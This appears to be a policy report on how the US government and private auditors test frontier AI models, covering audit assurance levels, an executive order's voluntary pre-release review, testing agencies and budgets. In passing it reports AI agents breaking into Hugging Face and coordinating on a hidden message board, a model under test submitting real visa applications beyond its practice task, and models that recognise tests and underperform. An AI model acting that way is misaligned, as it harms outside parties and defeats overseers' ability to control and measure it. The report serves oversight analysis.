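Private auditors could in theory avoid both Boeing's conflict of interest and the government's shortage of staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how this would work. In its definition, an outside auditor rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its practices against relevant standards. The auditor has deep and secure access to non-public information to do this. The paper proposes that private firms conduct the audits and public authorities oversee the firms, roughly as in financial auditing.

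The paper's main contribution is a scale of four AI Assurance Levels. Each level measures how confident the auditor can be in its conclusions, not how well the company performs, so an auditor could conclude at a high level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible.

At the lowest level, AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks on one system. The auditor can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off its safety filters, but sees only a limited set of internal documents. An audit at this level can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, or an obvious gap between a company's policy and its documents. It can't reveal undisclosed models or deliberate concealment, because the auditor takes the company's statements largely on trust. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all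 frontier AI.

AAL-2 takes months at least and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. Auditors get samples of logs and records of past incidents, safety decisions and how the company divides its computing power. They interview staff in several departments and repeat some of the company's own tests to see whether it ran them as described. The paper sets AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers and projects that it will become feasible by mid-2026, given some investment.

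At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, with access to the inner workings of every model, continuous automated monitoring, and authority to investigate anything. Any material change in the company's systems automatically downgrades its certificate. AAL-4 is designed for the possibility that the company is actively lying. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, tamper-evident logs record what the computers do, and specialists take hardware apart to look for manipulation. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon, but they described both dates as uncertain.

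The OpenAI incident shows why the differences matter. An AAL-1 audit of GPT-5.6 Sol could have been entirely accurate without covering the internal research model that did most of the damage. The paper calls it portfolio blindness when an auditor examines the most visible system and readers mistake the result for a verdict on the whole company. An AAL-2 audit might have found the agents' message board if the sample had included the right logs. Continuous monitoring at AAL-3 would have been much more likely to find it.

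Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, most outside evaluators of frontier AI models had no more access than ordinary customers. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. Assessments were one-off and focused on what a model could do, rarely examining how the company made decisions. Evaluators depended on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

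Auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit is the hardest problem to fix. Auditors missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard, and Brundage and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of challenging a few large clients that provide most of a firm's revenue. Such dependence would be hard for a specialized frontier AI auditor to avoid, because there are only a handful of potential clients. Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and new ways of paying auditors. A draft House bill would have the federal center license auditors and let it revoke a license for a material failure of independence, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan.

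The paper warrants some caution because its contributors would benefit if governments took their advice. They include people from METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and other organizations that test AI systems or could sell such audits. That doesn't make their diagnosis wrong, and they are frank about how weak current audits are. Evaluators who are independent of AI companies can also have opinions about AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long treated AI as a possible catastrophe.

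### The argument for federal testers

Cantwell's office wants federal agencies to lead the testing, and the argument for this has three main premises. They are not equally good.

Private auditors have least to offer where testing depends on secret knowledge. To judge whether a model's advice on a nuclear bomb trigger would work, an examiner has to know how such triggers work, and US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone produces it. A company can't solve this just by hiring experts. The government could share its knowledge by clearing a few company employees or writing tests for others to run, and Hassabis' standards body would work with the national laboratories in roughly this way. Even then, somebody with clearance would have to write the questions and mark the answers, so the government would in effect still be the examiner on nuclear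 matters, whoever was formally in charge. Testing depends less on secret knowledge in biology, where much of the dangerous knowledge is in published papers, and less still in hacking, where many of the best specialists work for private companies. Agencies may know of software flaws and enemy methods that nobody else does, so they have something to add, but they aren't the only competent testers.

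A federal tester is also more independent, because it earns nothing from a model's release and, if the law authorizes its tests, doesn't need a company's invitation, as METR did to investigate OpenAI. Critics answer that governments have interests too. The FAA came to favor Boeing without taking its money, and an administration that wants to beat China, or to use the models itself, may not welcome a test result that delays a release. Secrecy makes favoritism harder to spot. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

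Congress could reduce these risks by requiring published standards where secrecy allows, fixed deadlines, and a right to appeal to a court, and by protecting testers from dismissal for unwelcome findings. These standard remedies help, but they depend on a statute, and without one CAISSI's staff have been answering informally to the White House. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors partly because spreading the work keeps any single institution from controlling all oversight of AI. On present evidence, federal testers would be more independent of the companies than private auditors are, but less independent of the president.

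The remaining premise is that the harm could far exceed what a company owns. A pathogen or an attack on hospitals would hurt people who never used the model or agreed to its terms. Because a company can lose no more than it owns, it has too little reason to guard against much larger losses. Customers won't correct this either. Brundage and colleagues note that product-testing firms such as Underwriters Laboratories can succeed with voluntary certification when people avoid uncertified goods, but a buyer has much less reason to care about a danger that falls on strangers.

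This shows that the check should be compulsory, and arguably that a public authority should decide how much risk is acceptable, but not that civil servants must run the tests. The law could instead require developers to hire licensed auditors and make both liable for failures. Ramzanali's plan to have the testing agencies help infrastructure operators with repairs is a partial answer to this objection. A private auditor could pass on a warning, but would have less standing with a bank or a power company and no access to secret intelligence about who is likely to attack. The government's advantage is real in cybersecurity but smaller in biology, because laboratories can't fix weaknesses in the human body within a month.

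Staffing remains the practical objection to government testing, as it was at the FAA. The job would be more manageable if the government tested only the few most capable models, and only for dangers it has special knowledge of, leaving company-wide practices to auditors. Far fewer organizations build frontier models than supply aircraft parts. But an agency that can't recruit enough specialists even for that would end up relying on the developers' own test results, a first step toward delegating the testing to them.

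## How a model reaches government testers before release

Federal specialists can't test a model until its developer gives them access, and no federal law requires developers to give it. The main route now is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, eight weeks before Cantwell spoke. It invites developers to hand over models that are unusually good at hacking.

In May, Trump pulled an earlier version hours before the signing ceremony over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. That draft also made review voluntary, but its review window was 90 days rather than 30, and it lacked the final order's explicit statement that review is not mandatory.

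### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave three agencies 60 days to set up the process: the Treasury; the National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's electronic spying agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian agencies and companies defend their networks. This section uses an imaginary model, Heron, with invented dates, to show how the steps fit together.

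The process depends on a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models' advanced hacking ability. The threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" is also classified, so a developer can't simply look it up in advance. The NSA director determines whether a model is covered after consulting CISA's director, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, among others. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate."

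The developer then has to ask the government for a determination, which the order lets it do while the model is still under development. Suppose that on 11 January 2027, with Heron's training nearly finished, the company sees the model break into practice networks and asks for a determination. If the company had not asked, nothing in the order would have started the process. The order also sets no deadline for the government to answer. Suppose the NSA director designates Heron on 25 January.

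The company plans to give Heron to its first outside users on 1 March, so it can give the government access from 30 January. Thirty days is the maximum, and a company in a hurry could offer a week. The terms of access have to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that a federal store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers, so these terms are a sensible precaution.

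In February the company and the government together choose the trusted partners, organizations that receive a covered frontier model early so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same tool. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that might need such access. It also created a clearinghouse, launched in July as GOLD EAGLE, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. This part of the order is closest to what Ramzanali asked for, since he wanted testing to lead to repairs. Heron's partners get the model on 1 March, and the public gets it on 29 March.

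The order states what early access is for but not who qualifies. By early August, roughly 100 organizations had early access under unpublished criteria, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Access is valuable because a bank that has Heron for four weeks can fix security flaws its competitors don't know about. Nothing in the order would prevent officials from secretly giving one party's national committee early access before an election and refusing the other's, a hypothetical the Center for American Progress raises in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

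### What the 30 days come before

The order offers the government access to models for up to 30 days before companies "plan to release such models to other trusted partners." The word "other" suggests that the government is itself a trusted partner, and the first to get access. The Congressional Research Service also reads the window as ending when the other partners get the model. Many accounts instead describe the 30 days as a period before public release. Forlini (2026), for instance, wrote in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that companies have up to 30 days to submit models before their public release.

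Under the actual wording, the government gets Heron on 30 January, 58 days before the public launch on 29 March, because the partners' four weeks come on top of the government's 30 days. If the 30 days ran back from the public launch instead, the government would get the model on 27 February, only two days before the hospitals and banks.

The company chooses the length of that second interval, since the order sets no minimum, so partners might get a month or a few hours. If a company skips trusted partners, the clause gives no date to count from, though presumably everyone would count from the launch.

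OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process before the framework existed. OpenAI released it to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June, at the government's request, and to everyone on 9 July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" because the company had planned to open access immediately. De Mooy concludes from this episode that nobody has defined when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, or what happens when it ends. She proposes that the release go ahead by default when the period ends, unless officials invoke a specific legal power and explain why. The order has no such provision and states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court.

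### How far this falls short of Cantwell's call

Cantwell spoke of cyberattacks, pathogens and nuclear weapons, but the order's benchmark measures only hacking ability. A model that could guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. This gap may be smaller in practice, because the most capable general-purpose models tend to be good at many things. Heron might well be worth testing for biology too, and the order neither requires nor forbids testers to do so during their 30 days.

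No company has to take part, and the Congressional Research Service warns that this leaves a gap if major developers decline. It also warns that the review could miss dangers if the criteria are too narrow or the time is too short. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If Heron's developer heard on 20 February that its model had alarmed the testers, this order would not stop it from launching on schedule.

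A president could not have gone much further alone. Another article in Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would have required authority from an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. If that is right, only legislation could provide what Cantwell's office was asking for. Congress might still reuse part of the order. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) observes that section 3(c) rules out an AI licensing agency like the Food and Drug Administration but creates what such an agency would need, a government test of whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold.

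Several critics think the program is already compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary preapproval regime, and the Center for American Progress, well to the foundation's left, reaches much the same conclusion. Both point to the Commerce Department's export-control order against Anthropic, which came ten days after Trump signed the executive order, and to the limited release of GPT-5.6 two weeks later. After seeing the order against a competitor, OpenAI had an obvious reason to agree to a request.

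These cases show that officials could get two leading developers to do what they wanted in June. But both came before the framework was finished, so they are weaker evidence of what would happen to a company that refused a review now. This kind of pressure also wouldn't give Cantwell what her office asked for. A company that fears retaliation may hand over its model, but testers would still have no published standard, no duty to look at biology, and no assurance that the next administration will care about testing.

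### The unpublished framework

The order directed officials to design a voluntary framework that would set the terms on which a company hands over a model. On 3 August a White House official said they had finished it by the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials went through the framework with staff from invited companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told some of them that the government would not publish it.

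Outsiders know about the framework through people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Mills reported that it defines a covered frontier model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. That definition may be broader than the order's, since a national security risk could be biological. But nobody has clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk," so it's impossible to tell whether a model with dangerous biological knowledge would count. Various officials, rather than a single agency, would conduct the review.

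The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly specifies that nothing in it restricts them after release. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework was never going to be the right tool for leading Chinese open models, whose developers have no reason to cooperate with Washington. He has a point, but the exclusion also covers American developers who might have cooperated. Some of the exempt developers are unhappy about the exclusion because they fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

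Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to launch as possible. Testing a nearly finished model best shows what customers will get, but it happens too late to reveal problems during training and internal evaluations, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. Under another reported rule, models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs during the review, and "employees would be limited from accessing" them. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the review would also restrict internal use. It could just as easily mean federal employees, since the order requires protection against insiders who might leak or misuse a submitted model.

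It isn't known which companies have agreed to take part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in late August the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name them, though he wanted access to "all" models. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

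Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that litigates over government power, requested the framework from four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued them on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group asks for the framework's text, the terms of participation, the names of participants, and the criteria for granting or withholding access. It explicitly does not ask for the benchmark or the threshold, which are classified.

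Eight days later, 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, and the signers ranged from the Center for American Progress to Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group. They accepted that some portions might have to stay secret. But they argued that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could entrench those companies, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules. Several senators have also asked the administration for information.

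The White House has given little explanation for the secrecy. The official who announced that the framework was complete said that its being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for the reasons. TechRadar reports that the administration argues parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be confidential. That is a decent reason to hide the benchmark's tasks, but a poor one to hide who takes part and on what terms. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to avoid a bad score on them, and the tasks might show adversaries what the NSA finds difficult.

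American export controls are a precedent for drawing that line. De Mooy notes that the government has for decades published the encryption key lengths and computing speeds that trigger a review, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. Secrecy also undermines a program that companies join voluntarily. People familiar with the August meeting told Semafor that companies left out of the briefing might not opt in because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

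The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unknown about it. In September the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in the lawsuit. But by early November the Office of the National Cyber Director had declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

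### Training computation or measured ability

The order could have used a different trigger, the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a chip performs. President Biden's 2023 order set its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, a draft bill in Congress, uses the same number, as did SB 1047, a California bill. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

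A common rule of thumb for many models is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. Suppose a company trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³), or 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but about a quarter of the American one.

This trigger is attractive because a company can calculate the total before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check it against the company's hardware. If Heron's developer planned a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, it would know months ahead that the rules applied, without asking the NSA. But computation is only a rough guide to danger. De Mooy notes that a developer can structure a training run to stay under the threshold, that better algorithms can produce the same ability with fewer operations, and that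 further training can add abilities after the main run while using little computation. A small model trained intensively on hacking could therefore be more dangerous than a huge one trained to translate. Any fixed threshold will also cover fewer of the models it was meant to cover as methods improve.

Directly measuring what a model can do avoids that problem, but it can still miss a dangerous model. A benchmark for hacking doesn't detect skill in biology. A model may also score too low because it refuses the tasks, because the testers don't know how to get the best out of it, or because it recognizes the test and performs below its ability. Nobody can measure an ability before it exists, so a rule based only on test results gives no protection during the training that produces that ability. And under Executive Order 14409, there is no result unless the developer offers the model for testing.

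Both triggers also depend on the idea that a model has a fixed level of danger by itself. In a letter to the White House in May, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) argued that the abilities of today's frontier systems come from the combination of the model, the computing power and the scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. For example, a score for one agent working alone could easily have understated what hundreds of OpenAI agents managed together when they shared notes during the attack on Hugging Face. The group proposed making the developer the trigger, so that a company building frontier systems would face review whatever the size or score of a particular model. This rule could cover research models that a company never intends to release, which the present order leaves out, but it would be more likely to miss an unknown company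 that builds something dangerous on its first attempt.

De Mooy would combine the two triggers, using a published numerical threshold as a first screen, then testing for dangerous abilities and reviewing the model again after any major change. This seems better than relying on either trigger alone, because companies would know early from the threshold that they must come forward, and the tests would then show whether there is cause for concern. But a threshold low enough to catch small, specialized models would also catch many harmless ones, which testers would need time to clear.

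### The NSA as standard-setter and judge

The NSA director both sets the threshold and decides whether a given model has crossed it. If the benchmark is badly designed, the official who approved it will also apply it, and few outsiders can point out the mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this its main objection to the order. The required consultation with CISA and the White House provides some check, but those officials belong to the same small group.

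The federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research and development centers, which are nonprofit institutions that work for the government under long-term agreements. It names four: a national security center at MITRE, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Defense Department would designate qualified centers as outside assessors of the evaluation standards. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services that an outside assessor has examined. The federation also wants NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organization does.

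These centers already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess, which avoids the conflict of interest that weakens private auditors. The federation admits that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centers already work under Defense Department contracts.

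Those contracts also limit how independent the centers could be. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and a laboratory that depends on the department's money can more easily catch a technical error than resist a director who wants a particular answer. An intelligence agency may want a powerful hacking model for its own operations, which gives it a reason to see as many models as possible, whatever the danger to the public. Outside assessors would help most if they could report disagreements to someone other than the NSA, such as Congress's intelligence committees.

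## The federal agencies that test models

The NSA director decides which models the June order covers, but CAISSI, a NIST testing center much smaller than the NSA, seems to do most of the testing. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the Commerce Department manages the voluntary reviews and had used them for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by early October. CISA and the Energy Department's national laboratories have knowledge and contacts that CAISSI lacks, but they have a smaller role in the reviews.

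### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The center began as the AI Safety Institute, which Vice President Kamala Harris announced in November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models, according to a timeline on the wiki EA Crux Project. That November it convened a task force on national security risks, with members from the NSA, CISA, the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. This arrangement was fairly close to what Cantwell's office now wants, except that companies could decline to take part and the results were not binding.

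In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, says he shifted its mandate toward national security risks and foreign AI. He also made it the companies' main government contact for testing and research, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

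The center signed more agreements in 2026, with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST announced that these would let the government evaluate models before their public release, and that the center had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the new mandate. In May the Commerce Department deleted the section of its website about the three new agreements without giving a reason, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Testing evidently continued, since Google's top model was among those reviewed by October.

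The latest name dates from this autumn, after Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence." Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes this change in wording. The name appears to reflect the government's new vocabulary rather than a new mandate.

No statute defines the center's duties. They come from Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which makes nonbinding recommendations to agencies. A later secretary could therefore remove the duties as easily as Lutnick assigned them, and no company has to act on the center's findings.

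According to Transformer, the center is small but widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

### Departed directors and unpublished reports

In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic, and Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward that company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Stanciuc (2026) reported the resignation in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been acting head of the center since then.

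In early June, the administration also reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials asking them to let the center publish its research where possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). He argued that such research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He cited the center's evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found "shortcomings and risks."

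Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers choose their tools, and developers give the center confidential information. These reasons hardly apply to DeepSeek's open-weight models, which attackers can already test themselves. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November, contrasts the center's secrecy with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public. The center had still not resumed publishing, although members of Congress had been asking why since August.

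On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

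A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center. If so, the White House began helping to run it in about April, the month Burns lost his job. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether the three transfers have gone ahead.

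Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the AI industry. Others think that being nearer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Events in June lend some support to the second view. Transformer reports that the center seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took the model offline, but that the results had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers were fighting over. The advisers would find it harder to ignore a center that worked near them.

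The critics still have the stronger argument, at least while the center can't publish its results. An adviser who dislikes a result can now try to change it before anyone outside the government sees it, and outsiders would have no earlier version to compare it with.

### The NSA and CISA

The NSA has the best claim to test models for hacking ability. It breaks into foreign systems and protects the US government's most sensitive ones, so its staff know from practice what a serious attack requires. Its budget and headcount are classified, so outsiders can't tell how many people it assigns to AI models. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023, but what it publishes on AI is mostly advice on securing AI systems, not assessments of particular models.

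CISA has a firmer legal basis for domestic work, because Congress created it in 2018 as part of the Department of Homeland Security. It works with hospitals, utilities and local governments, which rarely deal with the NSA, so it is well placed to turn test results into repairs. It also contributes to GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

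CISA seems less likely to test models itself. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks with little help, CISA still didn't have access to it. The agency had a budget of about $3 billion in 2025, nearly all of it for other work, and lost roughly a third of its staff that year. In October, the Federal News Network commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026) called for the government to start rebuilding its expertise at once.

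### What the national laboratories can do

Ramzanali's answer to Cantwell relied on the Energy Department's 17 laboratories more than on any other part of the government. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore design nuclear weapons, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a warhead. These three employ roughly 40,000 people. The branch of the department that oversees them had a budget of about $24 billion in 2024, most of it for maintaining the nuclear arsenal.

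The laboratories can assess whether a nuclear weapon design from a model would work, which no company can do alone. If a model describes a trigger for a nuclear bomb, a company's reviewers can check whether the description matches published sources, but that doesn't show whether the trigger would work. A weapons physicist at Livermore can compare it with classified designs and with data from more than a thousand American nuclear tests, and can simulate it on a classified supercomputer. The physicist can also tell which of the model's errors would ruin the device and which a competent engineer would notice and fix. Companies can't buy this ability, because the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 keeps the knowledge classified.

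The laboratories also help the government detect real weapons programs, so they know where those programs get stuck. This knowledge is relevant to Ramzanali's point about supply chains. If the hardest step is getting enriched uranium, a model that helps a buyer evade export controls may add much more danger than one that explains the physics well.

Their advantage is smaller in biology, where less of the knowledge is secret. Still, several laboratories study pathogens, and some of their scientists have access to intelligence about what hostile states have tried.

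Even so, section 3 of the June order gives the Energy Department no named role, probably because the order's benchmark measures only hacking, where the department has no special claim. The omission makes sense for the order but leaves a large gap in the system Cantwell described, because the government's nuclear weapons designers don't work at the agencies the order names. CAISSI could fill part of this gap informally. IFP expects it to develop tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with the Energy Department or Homeland Security.

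The department's main AI program, the Genesis Mission, is meant to use AI in science rather than to test models. Trump launched it in November 2025, and it brings together companies, universities, the national laboratories and 15 federal agencies, according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website. Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it and chosen 278 projects, Lau and colleagues report.

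The program also complicates the case for having the laboratories test models. Transformer notes that the Energy Department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so the department would be judging its partners' products. Some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving CAISI into the departments of Energy, War or State, because the Commerce Department's mission is to promote economic growth, which could conflict with safety. A move to Energy would give the center better access to nuclear expertise, but it would replace Commerce's conflict of interest with the one created by Energy's partnership with AI companies.

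### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, as members.

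None of the four leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force comes from NIST or the Energy Department. The task force is not a testing body and has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It can recommend, coordinate and put pressure on companies. Its main product will be a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and what the federal government should be responsible for.

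The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for this work that ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI risk. The study will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. That is broader than the June order's benchmark and closer to Cantwell's list, although nuclear weapons aren't named as a separate subject. The members did not discuss any new laws or rules.

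By then the task force had already taken its first action, a warning that AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and quickly repair any harm. Its leaders wrote that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that an incident Anthropic disclosed in October prompted the warning. Anthropic said a model under test was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website. Between May and August it submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

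The threat is hard to assess, because an agency with no statutory powers can't fine companies for reporting late. Officials would have to use other powers, such as export controls or government contracts. The task force also has to decide what companies should report. Officials will get more reports than anyone can read if every failed attempt to leave a sandbox counts, but counting only confirmed damage would miss early signs like the message board that OpenAI's agents set up in May.

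Michael must now design a reporting system that addresses this. Curi places him among the officials wary of slowing model development or adding regulation, unlike Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who have quietly encouraged some oversight. He may still design a good system, because someone who dislikes reviews before release has reason to want a quick warning when something goes wrong.

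The day after the meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train AI systems, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in began at this stage, which the June order leaves out. The task force has since urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page on a software vendor's site and a fairly weak source. Such a policy would make sense, since a company that expects to be punished for reporting an incident has a reason to understate it. But the policy would need limits, or a company could escape the consequences of its negligence by reporting it first.

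### Who is in charge

No agency is clearly in charge. The NSA director designates models, CAISI tests them, the Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and Clayton coordinates policy. The president's advisers seem to make the important decisions.

CAISI carried out extra safety tests on GPT-5.6 during the model's limited release. A White House official later denied having given OpenAI permission, saying that "no such permission is required or granted." The tests therefore had no defined consequence, which falls well short of the lead role Cantwell's office wants for federal agencies.

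The task force may clarify which agency does what, but it may also spread the work further. Kupor told Curi that one outcome could be dividing AI regulation among federal agencies. That would suit dangers as different as hacking and nuclear weapons. But someone would still have to combine the agencies' test results for each model and decide what happens when one agency is alarmed and another isn't.

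### Whether the agencies could carry the load

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026. Congress provided $10 million, and the rest was half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for about 43 of them and leave nothing for computing.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of that of its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute. Transformer writes that the institute has almost six times CAISI's money and more than three times its staff. The budget ratios differ mainly because the Associated Press counts only the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress. Both imply a British budget of roughly $80 to $90 million. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it spent the same share of its total government budget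 as Britain does.

OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found, according to Transformer. This may understate CAISI's work, because the administration had told it not to publish and it may have shared its findings in secret. Even so, the British government apparently learned a good deal about American models that the US government either didn't find or won't discuss.

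IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the AI Action Plan assigns to it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for 2027. FAS's *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged center costing $67 to $155 million a year, plus $155 to $275 million to set up, partly for secure computing facilities. Both organizations want a bigger center, and IFP used the British institute's staffing as one of its guides, which helps explain why its figure is close to the British budget. The Genesis Mission's $5 billion would cover IFP's full estimate for almost 60 years, so the government can afford the testing.

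If each of the six companies that signed the White House pact in September released a major model every 110 days, the interval in the estimate that Gomez and colleagues cite, there would be about 20 models a year to review. If each review lasted the full 30 days, one or two would be under way at any time. A center with 40 good specialists could probably manage that if it tested only for hacking ability, though not comfortably. Its testers have to try different tools and instructions to find out what a model can do at its best, then read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem or the test was faulty.

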